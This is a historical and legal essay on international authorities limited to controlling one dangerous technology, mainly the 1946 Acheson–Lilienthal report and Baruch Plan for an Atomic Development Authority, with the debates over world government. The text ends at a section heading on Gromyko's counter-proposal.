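# Global authorities limited to controlling one dangerous technology

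## Limited remits and the two charges against world government

A limited-purpose authority is an international body that has binding power over its members on one subject only. Most proposals for such bodies concern dangerous technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's dangerous nuclear activities. Each state would have kept control of its own courts, schools and taxes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level) whose only job would be to prevent catastrophe. More recent plans would allow only one multinational organisation to build the most powerful AI systems, or ban everyone from building them. Governments have also created related bodies, including Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and the International Atomic Energy Agency,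 whose inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Critics have long brought two charges against world government. The tyranny charge is that a body strong enough to govern the world would be strong enough to oppress it, with nobody left to stop it. The infeasibility charge is that states will not create such a body, or will not obey it once it exists. People who propose limited-purpose authorities hope to escape both charges by asking for much less. Their case therefore depends heavily on the remit, meaning the list of activities an authority may carry out, license, inspect or forbid.

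### General sovereignty and attributed powers

A state has general sovereignty, which means it may make rules on any subject and decide for itself which subjects to regulate. A parliament that has never regulated drones can start next week without anyone's permission. International organisations, by contrast, have only the powers that their founding treaties give them, expressly or by implication. Lawyers call these attributed powers.

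The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, applied the principle to nuclear weapons in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) had asked the Court whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. A specialised UN agency may ask the Court for an opinion only if it is authorised to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found that the WHO's request met the first two conditions but not the third. By eleven votes to three, it declined to answer.

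The judges accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect populations in case someone uses them, but not that it may address whether their use is legal. The weapons would do the same harm to health whether a state used them lawfully or not, and the WHO would have to respond in the same way. The health assembly argued that no health service could cope with even one nuclear weapon, so the only option was prevention, which required clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO may take only those preventive steps that fall within the functions in its constitution. The judges added that if an agency could rule on the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives, the notion of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing.

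This follows from the rule that international organisations, unlike states, have no "general competence". Under what the Court called the "principle of speciality", states give an organisation its powers, and the limits of those powers depend on the common interests that the states have entrusted to it. The judges took the rule from a 1927 opinion by the Court's predecessor about the European Commission of the Danube, which regulated navigation on the river. Under that opinion, the commission had only the functions that its statute gave it, but it could exercise them to the full except where the statute restricted it. An authority over a dangerous technology could likewise have a narrow remit and strong powers within it.

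The Court also considered the UN system as a whole, in which the UN has "powers of general scope" and the agencies around it have "sectorial powers". The use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament are the UN's responsibility, so the WHO had asked about matters outside its own remit. The Court answered the General Assembly's own question about nuclear weapons on the same day, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

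The request failed even though a majority of the WHO's members had voted for it. The ICJ agreed that each organ of an organisation must "in the first place at least" determine its own jurisdiction. But a procedurally correct vote cannot validate a decision that lies outside the organisation's powers, and the judges, reading the WHO constitution for themselves, disagreed with the health assembly that the request was within them. The Court was able to check the WHO partly because the WHO needed an opinion from it. An organisation that oversteps its powers by simply acting, and has no reason to go before judges, does not face the same obstacle.

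Attributed powers are less rigid than this case makes them look, because an organization can also hold powers "by implication". In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents. The UN Charter mentions no such power. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for the damage to itself, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the damage to the victim.

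The ICJ said that a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, whereas an organisation has only those that follow from the tasks its members gave it, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The UN's members had given it political tasks that it could not perform if every claim needed joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. It also sent agents on dangerous missions, and they could not act independently if they had to rely on their home governments for protection. The judges concluded that the UN must have the powers conferred on it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". They added that this did not make the UN a state, still less "a super-State", whatever that expression might mean. They also held that the UN could bring such claims against states that had never joined it.

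In the *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949), the American judge Green Hackworth accepted an implied power to claim for the UN's own losses, which he thought an organisation needs in order to protect itself. He rejected an implied power to claim on the victim's behalf. In his view, an implied power must be necessary to exercise a power that the treaty expressly grants, and he saw no such necessity. The majority applied a much looser test, based on the organisation's duties. The Court quoted that test in 1996 and found that the WHO did not meet it, so even the looser test limits which powers can be implied. How much can be implied in a given case depends largely on how broadly the founders worded the organisation's purpose and on which other bodies already work in the same field.

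### Mitrany's separate bodies for separate tasks

The political case for such organisations owes most to David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain. During the Second World War, many internationalists hoped to move at least part of the nation-state's political power to a global organisation or a world state (Rosenboim 2013). Mitrany's pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943) proposed to set aside the constitutional question. Governments would create a separate international body for each shared task, and the task would determine the body's membership, geographic reach and powers. Railways might need a continental organisation, shipping one that spanned oceans, and aviation a global one.

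Mitrany thought that governments could hand over sovereignty through a function, but not by signing a formula. When they entrust a body with a job and the means to do it, they also give it a slice of their sovereignty. Over time, enough of these slices would move the real seat of authority away from the old states. Mitrany counted this as a merit of his scheme, but someone who fears world government could read it as a warning.

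David Mitrany distrusted grand designs. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), he wrote "I represent an anxiety" and complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

An authority over one dangerous technology descends from this idea, but Mitrany had in mind many bodies, most of them supplying services that their members wanted. He suggested that these bodies could help keep the peace by withholding their services from a government that threatened others. An authority whose main job is to forbid something has no service to withhold unless its founders also give it one to provide.

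### The tyranny charge

Immanuel Kant made the classic statement of the charge in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), although much of his argument leans toward world government. Kant thought that states with no common law above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, much as individuals would be without a state. Individuals escape this condition by submitting to public laws backed by force. Kant conceded that, according to reason, states should do the same and form a world republic. He settled for a voluntary league of free states because governments would not accept the republic, and because each state already has a lawful order inside its borders, so the others have no right to force it under a new one.

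Later in the essay, Kant warns against one power outgrowing its rivals and absorbing them all. He argues that laws lose their force as the territory under a single government expands. The result is a soulless despotism, which destroys whatever good was growing in people and then collapses into anarchy. He prefers a world of separate states, kept apart by language and religion, because their rivalry keeps them in balance, even though such a world always carries the risk of war.

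John Rawls, the American political philosopher, adopted the conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that a world government would either be a global despotism or rule over a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept rising up to win their freedom. He defined world government as a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He did not object to international organisations as such, and expected peoples to found common bodies for trade and lending, along with something like the UN. He allowed that in grave cases such organisations might impose sanctions or even intervene by force.

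Kant and Rawls both combine two separable fears about world government, that it would be too powerful and that it would be too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* treats these as separate objections. The objections to its power include the worry, which the entry credits to the political theorist Michael Walzer, that a single government would erase the differences between cultures. Another worry, listed under weakness, is that so remote an authority would dilute the laws until they meant nothing. The despotism Kant feared has both faults, with feeble laws and crushing rule.

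### The infeasibility charge

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, spent much of the 1940s arguing with advocates of world government. Niebuhr (1942) divided the planners of the post-war order into idealists and realists, and complained that the idealists imagined a central pool of power without asking where that power would come from. In a 1946 essay quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he attacked the idea that government is a contract. Human communities, he wrote, "had a long history of organic cohesion" before they began to alter or extend it on purpose. He also noticed that much of the American enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

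Niebuhr made the full argument in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He claimed first that nobody can create a government by decree, because people's obedience to a government depends on a community that already exists. The American founders, a favourite example of the world federalists, were perfecting a union among colonies that had already fought a war together. His second claim was that a government, once it exists, can do only a little to create the community it lacks. Police can deal with a stubborn minority, but they cannot hold together a society that has split down the middle, because their force comes from that society and fails when it does.

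Niebuhr then thought the world had far too little of the cohesion that a world government would need. The sources he found were economic interdependence, a sense of obligation to all human beings and the fear of atomic war. Peoples have often united because they feared a common enemy, but he knew of no case in which they had united because they feared each other. He also did not expect any constitution, however clever, to persuade the Soviet Union to join a body in which its rivals could outvote it.

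An article in an international law journal, *Problem of World Government*, argued similarly at the time that law must have roots in social and political realities or end up as futile as the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war. It took the defects of the United Nations as evidence that the organisation fitted the world as it was. According to *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence* (Moore, 2020), Niebuhr also strongly supported the UN and valued the Security Council veto, which let the great powers cooperate where they could and kept the organisation from acting where they could not.

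The reply that a limited world government would be easier to achieve is as old as these objections. In 1948, a contributor to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *World Government* called full world government a straw man and thought a limited one "entirely feasible" within a few years. He wanted the United States to lead in converting the UN into such a government, and believed that a world war was otherwise inevitable. The UN was not converted, and no world war has followed. However, Niebuhr was writing about full government, and defenders of limited authorities can still dispute how much community must already exist for a body with a single task to work.

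### Four questions about any limited authority

The label "limited" gives very little information about what an authority could do. Four questions help distinguish one such body from another.

An authority's power depends on what it alone may do and what it may forbid, as well as on the subject it covers. An inspectorate that visits nuclear plants and a monopoly that owns them are both limited to nuclear energy, but only the inspectorate leaves states free to build the plants. The Danube opinion allows an authority to hold complete power within a narrow subject.

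Authorities differ in their means of enforcement. In 1949 the UN could protest, negotiate and ask for an inquiry, but it could take a state before a tribunal only with that state's consent. Other bodies might have inspectors with a right of entry, control over supplies of fuel or equipment, the power to fine, or soldiers. An authority that has none of these must rely on its members for them, so the stronger members decide in practice when it acts.

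The WHO at first decided for itself whether something fell within its remit, and judges then decided differently. If no outside judge has the last word, an authority can enlarge its own remit by interpretation, which gives it part of what distinguishes a state from an organisation. The implied-powers test makes this problem worse when the founders define the task as an outcome, such as preventing anyone anywhere from building a certain weapon, because a great many powers might be essential to achieving it.

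The authority's members may have a veto, a right to withdraw or the power to amend or end the treaty, or they may have given up all of these. A right to withdraw protects a member against an authority that abuses its power, but it also lets any member become a hold-out, a state outside the agreement that remains free to pursue the forbidden technology.

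## How the Atomic Development Authority was meant to work

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. They called for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how such control would operate. To prepare a plan for the commission, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

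The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The other three came from industry: Chester Barnard from a telephone company, Charles Thomas from the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne from General Electric. The group toured Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched its uranium. They disagreed widely at first and expected only to list options, but within about seven weeks they had agreed on a single plan.

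*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous work on atomic energy. Nations and their citizens could do the rest under light supervision. Oppenheimer was the report's main author, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101. Byrnes published the report on 28 March 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

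### Why inspectors could not enforce a simple ban

The consultants started from the obvious proposal after Hiroshima, which was to outlaw the bomb, let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes and send inspectors to catch cheats. They unanimously rejected it because peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that produces useful heat can also produce plutonium for a bomb. If governments own such reactors, little more than their promises keeps the plutonium out of weapons, and inspectors must watch almost everything to check that they keep them.

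*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, available in full at Atomic Archive, cites an estimate in its opening section that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check the instruments and accounts, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. Companies would lose some of their industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

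Barnard and colleagues also doubted that capable people would become inspectors, and compared the likely recruits to the men who joined prohibition squads to hunt for illegal alcohol. They thought such a force would fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for factories that worked on principles it didn't know.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report objected to inspection mainly because it would leave national rivalry in place. A government that meant to keep its promise would still worry that its neighbours might break theirs, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own. Every inspection would also cast doubt on the host government's honesty in front of its own citizens.

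These were predictions, because nobody had yet tried to inspect a nuclear industry on this scale. Governments later adopted inspection anyway. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that the present rules allow countries to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and rely on inspectors to detect any diversion.

### What the Authority would own and run

The Authority's first task would be to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. The Acheson–Lilienthal report said that it must own these materials wherever they occur in useful quantities, or control them through leases. It would survey the world for new deposits, do all the mining, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium. The report did not settle how the Authority would compensate existing owners or which mines it would work when it did not need them all.

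The consultants chose uranium because it is the only natural material that can sustain the chain reaction an atomic explosion needs. In that reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. Thorium cannot sustain one by itself, but someone with a fair amount of uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material, so the consultants included it in case some uranium escaped control. They dismissed talk that common materials such as clay might soon yield atomic energy. If that had been true, no authority could have owned the raw materials.

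Nuclear Policy 101 says people in 1946 thought uranium was extremely scarce, so mining looked easy to control. The consultants wrote that uranium and thorium were relatively abundant and that prospectors would find many new sources. But they understood from the experts that rich deposits formed only in special conditions, so the Authority would need access only to limited areas. Uranium has since turned out to be much more plentiful than the planners of the 1940s expected, which would have given the Authority far more ground to watch.

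The Authority would also build and run every plant that enriches uranium, which means raising the uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes bombs possible. It would run every reactor designed to make plutonium and every plant that extracts the plutonium. It would take over America's plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Since these reactors give off a great deal of heat, the Authority would become a large producer of electricity. The consultants suggested that it could hand the power to the host country at the plant and let that country handle distribution and pricing.

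Finally, only the Authority would study atomic explosives, mainly because without this research it would soon be unable to tell which activities could lead to a bomb. The consultants thought the research might also have some peaceful by-products.

### Why a secret mine would be proof of a violation

The consultants' central argument was that ownership makes inspection easier. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore goes and what the government intends to do with it. If only the Authority may mine, every other uranium mine is illegal, whatever the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light".

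Suppose a fictional country, Varenia, wants a bomb. Under a ban policed by inspectors, it is allowed to mine 500 tonnes of uranium a year for its power stations, and it secretly diverts 25 tonnes of that to weapons. To detect this, the inspectors must measure the ore, the milling losses and the stocks accurately enough to see that 5 per cent is missing. If they do, Varenian officials can reply that the ore was poorer than expected. The inspectors must then show that the missing uranium exists and is going into weapons. Foreign governments have to decide which technical account to believe, and the most nervous may start their own weapons programmes while they wait.

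Suppose the Authority runs all the mines in Varenia. Its own staff keep the accounts, so Varenia cannot simply falsify them. The government decides to open a secret mine in a remote valley. The Authority's geologists know from a survey that the valley contains ore, and one of them hears about a new road and a mill. The Authority needs to establish only whether someone is digging uranium there. It does not have to weigh the ore, trace it or prove what anyone intends. It can also raise the alarm at the first step towards a bomb, years before there is any plutonium to hide.

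If Varenia does not admit the geologists, the Authority needs some way to get in. The Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested that the Authority could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they could ask Varenia to grant access. The report considered this limited enough in its effect on sovereignty to be practical, but acknowledged that it raised many questions. Varenia could refuse the request. Other governments would learn a good deal from a refusal, but they would still have to decide what to do.

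Under the ban, even a country that wants uranium only for hospitals and power stations gives up the right to mine it, so that a country seeking weapons cannot pass off its mining as peaceful. For the same reason, building a plutonium-producing reactor without the Authority breaks the rule, even if the builder only wants the heat.

The Authority would still have to find secret mines, and the consultants were inconsistent about whether a weapons effort could be hidden. In an early chapter, Barnard and colleagues warned that it might be possible to conceal even the vast effort needed to make bombs, though they thought governments could reduce the danger. Later, in the chapter on the Authority's functions, they said that it should be impossible to hide an effort large enough to be a threat. The second claim is based on the size of such an effort. A country would need mines, mills, reactors or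 enrichment plants, and a great deal of electricity, which would give the Authority several chances to notice. This is a good reason to expect detection, but a weaker one for a small programme or one that extracts uranium from ore already mined for another metal.

### Why the Authority would develop the technology

The consultants insisted on an agency that would develop atomic energy, rather than one that only owned the mines and plants. Barnard and colleagues wrote that a ban on all uses, enforced by "an army of inspectors roaming the earth", would exhaust people and provide no security.

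One reason for the authority to do more than police the field was that it needed technical knowledge. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power, which would make a secret copy easy to spot. The consultants thought this would probably always be so, but noted that "it is not a law of nature". Somebody might invent a smaller plant, and an agency that only policed the field would not recognise it. They were right to worry, because gas centrifuges, which later replaced diffusion plants, use far less electricity and fit into much smaller buildings.

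Another reason was that developing a new source of power would attract good scientists, while a job spent looking for other people's bad faith would not. The consultants gave the example of the airlines, whose growth had drawn able young people. They also hoped that the same staff would do research and visit national laboratories, so that a visiting engineer could give useful advice while noticing anything odd.

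Running the plants would also let the Authority design them to make cheating difficult, whereas an outside inspector has to deal with whatever the owner has built. The Acheson–Lilienthal report said that the Authority might leave certain uranium deposits alone because their output was hard to audit, or choose one enrichment method over another because it was easier to control.

Like the bodies Mitrany proposed, the Authority would therefore have offered services, such as leased fuel, electricity and technical advice. But it would also have been the only body legally allowed to own bomb material or study bomb design, so governments had more reason to fear it than to fear a corps of inspectors.

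### The line between dangerous and safe activities

In the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants limited the Authority's monopoly to "dangerous" nuclear activities. They warned that countries would find a complete monopoly hard to live under and might withdraw their support, and that it would change American industry for the worse.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle changes. The problems were getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning them into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only an early step towards a bomb. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not contribute to a weapon whatever the operator intended. Small quantities did not count as dangerous.

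| Activity | Class in 1946 | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | Anyone |
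| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Nations, with a licence and leased fuel |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Nations, with a licence, leased fuel and frequent visits |

Denatured fuel contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would keep ownership of this fuel and lease it to governments, which would deal with their own universities and companies. A government that wanted a research reactor would send the Authority its design, receive advice and approval, and accept visits as a term of the lease. For power reactors, the consultants suggested building in permanent iron or lead parts to leave no room to insert uranium and make plutonium. They judged that even a dozen research reactors in one country would not produce enough material to matter.

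The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactor that made its fuel. If atomic power became a major industry, the Authority would therefore run about half of it as an international monopoly, despite its narrow remit.

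The summary of the Acheson–Lilienthal report says that the line between safe and dangerous activities is not sharp and might shift in either direction, and that the Authority should keep re-examining it. The chapter on organisation lists possible ways of approving changes without choosing among them. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, others only that of a UN organ such as the Security Council, and others only an administrative decision by the Authority itself, which would then decide part of its own remit. The consultants wanted the charter to define the clear cases and wanted as much as possible to stay in national hands, but they knew that a fixed list would go out of date. They asked, without answering, how a government could be made to give up an activity that new discoveries had shown to be dangerous.

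Oppenheimer was open about how much the plan asked of states, and he plainly saw the Authority as a government despite its narrow remit. In *The New York Times Magazine* in June 1946, he said the plan proposed that "in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*. He added that in this field nations would give up their sovereignty and there would be no legal veto.

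### Whether denaturing could make fuel safe

The classification of some activities as safe depended heavily on denaturing, which meant adding an isotope to make nuclear fuel unusable in bombs. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Barnard and colleagues said that denatured uranium-235 or plutonium would not work in a bomb by any method then known unless someone first removed the denaturant, which would take complex plants and considerable skill. They doubted that anyone would find a way to make a bomb from the denatured material directly, and said that the attempt would need a very large scientific effort. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, but added that new developments might change this.

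Many readers missed the caution. Time magazine called the statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. To correct the misunderstanding, Groves gathered leading Manhattan Project scientists, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) released their statement. Twelve people signed it, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the five consultants.

The scientists said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety and that the consultants had never claimed it could. According to the State Department release, a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it would need only some months. The scientists warned against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also disclosed that in some cases denaturing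 would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

For uranium, the idea has held up fairly well. Uranium with a low share of uranium-235 cannot explode in a bomb unless it is enriched further. How long that takes depends on whether the bomb-maker already has enrichment plants, as the scientists said in 1946.

The idea failed for plutonium. The denaturants are isotopes such as plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. In a simple design like that of the Nagasaki bomb, these neutrons can start the chain reaction too soon, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. According to Nuclear Policy 101, scientists already knew in 1946 of designs that might overcome this problem, and American tests proved them later in the 1940s. The US Department of Energy officially concluded in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*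 (1997) that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, although some are less convenient and efficient than others. The department's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a successful American test in 1962 that used reactor-grade plutonium and yielded less than 20 kilotons. The government declassified this fact in 1977. People have argued about how closely the 1962 material resembled plutonium from ordinary power stations, but the 1997 conclusion does not depend on that test.

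The consultants classed power reactors as safe because they assumed the fuel was nearly useless for weapons. If leased plutonium can go into a bomb, a reactor that runs on it is dangerous by the consultants' own test. The Authority would have had to take over those reactors as well, or supply them only with low-enriched uranium. Either way, its control over ordinary electricity generation would have grown without anyone in the Authority seeking more power. The charter would have needed a way to make that change, and the governments that had built the reactors would have had strong reasons to resist it.

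### Siting the plants and surviving a seizure

The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants. They said in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that a UN guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token against the host country's army. They relied instead on the plants' locations to protect them.

In 1946 the important American facilities were at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, all in the United States. Other countries had no protection except American goodwill or a secret programme of their own. The consultants proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance, and that the charter should probably contain the plan for this. The Authority would choose which countries received the dangerous plants on security grounds, even where another site would have been cheaper. The host could then choose the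 location within its borders that best suited its economy. Safe power stations could go to the countries that bid the most for them.

If a host government sent troops into the Authority's plutonium plant, everyone would know immediately, and there would be no innocent explanation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report calculated that the government would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. During that year, the other hosts would have similar plants on their own territory. The report's section on the transition said that a clear warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". The last line of defence was therefore for other governments to seize the plants in their own countries, which would end the Authority.

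The year of warning depended on several other precautions. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as was economical, denature them or store them in low concentrations where it could, and choose plant designs that were hard to convert. Without these precautions, the warning would be shorter. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that a country that already had the other parts of a bomb could insert separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within days or hours. A government planning a seizure would presumably have prepared those parts. The warning would also be shorter because denaturing is a weak safeguard for plutonium.

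The balance also protected some countries better than others. The consultants promised that none of the major powers would need to feel insecure. A small country with no plant on its soil would have no plant to take over and would depend on its friends. Placing plants around the world would also spread the means to make bombs, since a country that could not have built a plutonium plant would have one inside its borders with a token guard.

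On the other hand, the Authority would have struggled to tyrannise anyone, because it could not hold its own plants against a host country's army. States' main protection from the Authority was that they kept their armies, though those armies could also destroy it. The consultants also wanted a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

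### Handing over American knowledge in stages

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and most of the knowledge of how to make them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that this monopoly would largely disappear within five to twenty years whatever Washington did, so the plan would only hasten its end. The report proposed giving up the monopoly in stages. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, since nothing else could work without that, then production plants, and then explosives.

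The covering letter from Acheson's committee, printed at the front of Barnard and colleagues' report, set out four steps for releasing information. During the talks, the Americans would reveal enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work. Once governments had created the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge. It would get the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only when it took over research on explosives.

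The committee estimated that the first step might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five, although it doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build one that quickly. The consultants were less sure because they did not know how far any rival had got. They thought the saving might be a year or so, or nothing significant. They also warned that excessive secrecy could keep the Authority from ever getting started, because it could not protect the world from a technology it did not understand.

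The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the Authority, or when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government. At least some of the important plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. The consultants presented this as a safeguard, and for Americans it was, but a rival government would have to open its territory to the Authority's geologists at the beginning, while the United States still had its bombs.

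The consultants thought governments could negotiate the timetable separately from the design. They expected the order of the later steps to affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether it worked once they had. After Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, the timetable became one of the Soviet Union's reasons for rejecting it.

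## The Baruch Plan and the failure of the negotiations

On 18 March 1946, ten days before Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, President Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, attributes the choice largely to domestic politics. Many in Congress were reluctant to let atomic secrets out of the country, and they trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had stated in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

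Baruch resented the idea of being a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. The consultants declined to work under him, partly so they could criticise him if they disagreed. He chose mostly bankers for his delegation, but he kept nearly all of the consultants' design. His main change concerned what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

### Punishment without a veto

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, at the commission's opening session. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full speech. Baruch gave the Authority much the same powers as the consultants had proposed, but was less definite about control of the mines. The Authority would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and the form of control would depend on the type of deposit. According to a US Department of Energy history on the OSTI website, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan left out enforcement because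 its drafters did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought that nobody would have faith in a treaty without penalties, and he wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

Baruch listed five offences: possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Governments would agree on the penalties in advance, in the treaty. He added that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

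Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Either the Soviet Union or the United States could therefore have vetoed its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch said. He argued there would be no time for long debate, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He stressed he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem".

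The exception covered only one subject, but on that subject a majority could have ordered action against a great power. Baruch did not say what the action would be or whose soldiers would carry it out. His delegation had discussed this with the State Department in mid-May. According to a historian of the world federalist movement writing for the Global Governance Forum, Acheson replied that there were only two ways to go beyond the early warning in the consultants' plan. Nations could promise by treaty to go to war against a violator, which he thought meant little, or set up a world government, which he thought meant even less. Acheson later explained that a government works only if about 95 per cent of the people accept it, and fails when 20 per cent will not go along. Niebuhr would publish much the same argument three years later.

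Baruch also did little to reassure suspicious listeners that the exception would stay narrow. In the same speech, he said that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet, and that before a country gave up a winning weapon it would need protection against biological weapons and gas too, and perhaps against war itself.

### Oppenheimer's claim about world government

Baruch avoided calling the Authority a government, but Oppenheimer, who had briefed him, called it one in a speech in Pittsburgh on 16 May 1946. *Atomic Explosives* (Oppenheimer, 1946), published in *Chemical and Engineering News* on 25 May, contains the same passage. *The New York Times Magazine* reprinted the speech in June as "The Atom Bomb as a Great Force for Peace".

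Oppenheimer began by agreeing with the world federalists on almost everything. He accepted that permanent peace required world government, that international law would have to apply to individuals, and that an authority subject to a veto could not control atomic energy. He disagreed with people who thought all this was "directly possible, in their full and ultimately necessary scope". He then claimed that the plan would set up a world government in the field of atomic energy, and repeated the words "in this field" for each element of that government. He said that sovereignty could end only through conquest or partial renunciation. The plan called for a renunciation "sufficient, but not more than sufficient" for the Authority to exist and do its work.

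Oppenheimer therefore meant the phrase literally, but only for one field. He wanted the transfer of power to go further, hoping that a commitment "once made in one field, can be extended to others". He compared the Authority to the American federal government, which he doubted would exist if it had not had useful work to do. The Global Governance Forum's historian points out that he never called for a world state or for scrapping the UN Charter. But he described a broader world government as "ultimately necessary", so he saw the narrow remit as a beginning, and Mitrany had hoped for something similar. The Authority's most prominent designer had thus confirmed to anyone who feared world government that it might lead there.

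Oppenheimer also specified that he meant a *legal* veto, since any nation could still refuse to ratify the charter, withdraw later or break its terms. In any of these cases, he thought, there would be no Authority. He rejected giving an international agency atomic bombs. They were not "police weapons", he wrote, because they could not discriminate between the innocent and the guilty, and governments would be tempted to seize the stocks. The Authority would have had sovereignty over atomic energy only as long as its members accepted it.

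Oppenheimer was especially pessimistic about the Soviet Union. According to 1946 notes by Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, in the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, Oppenheimer considered the system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system".

### Gromyko's counter-proposal

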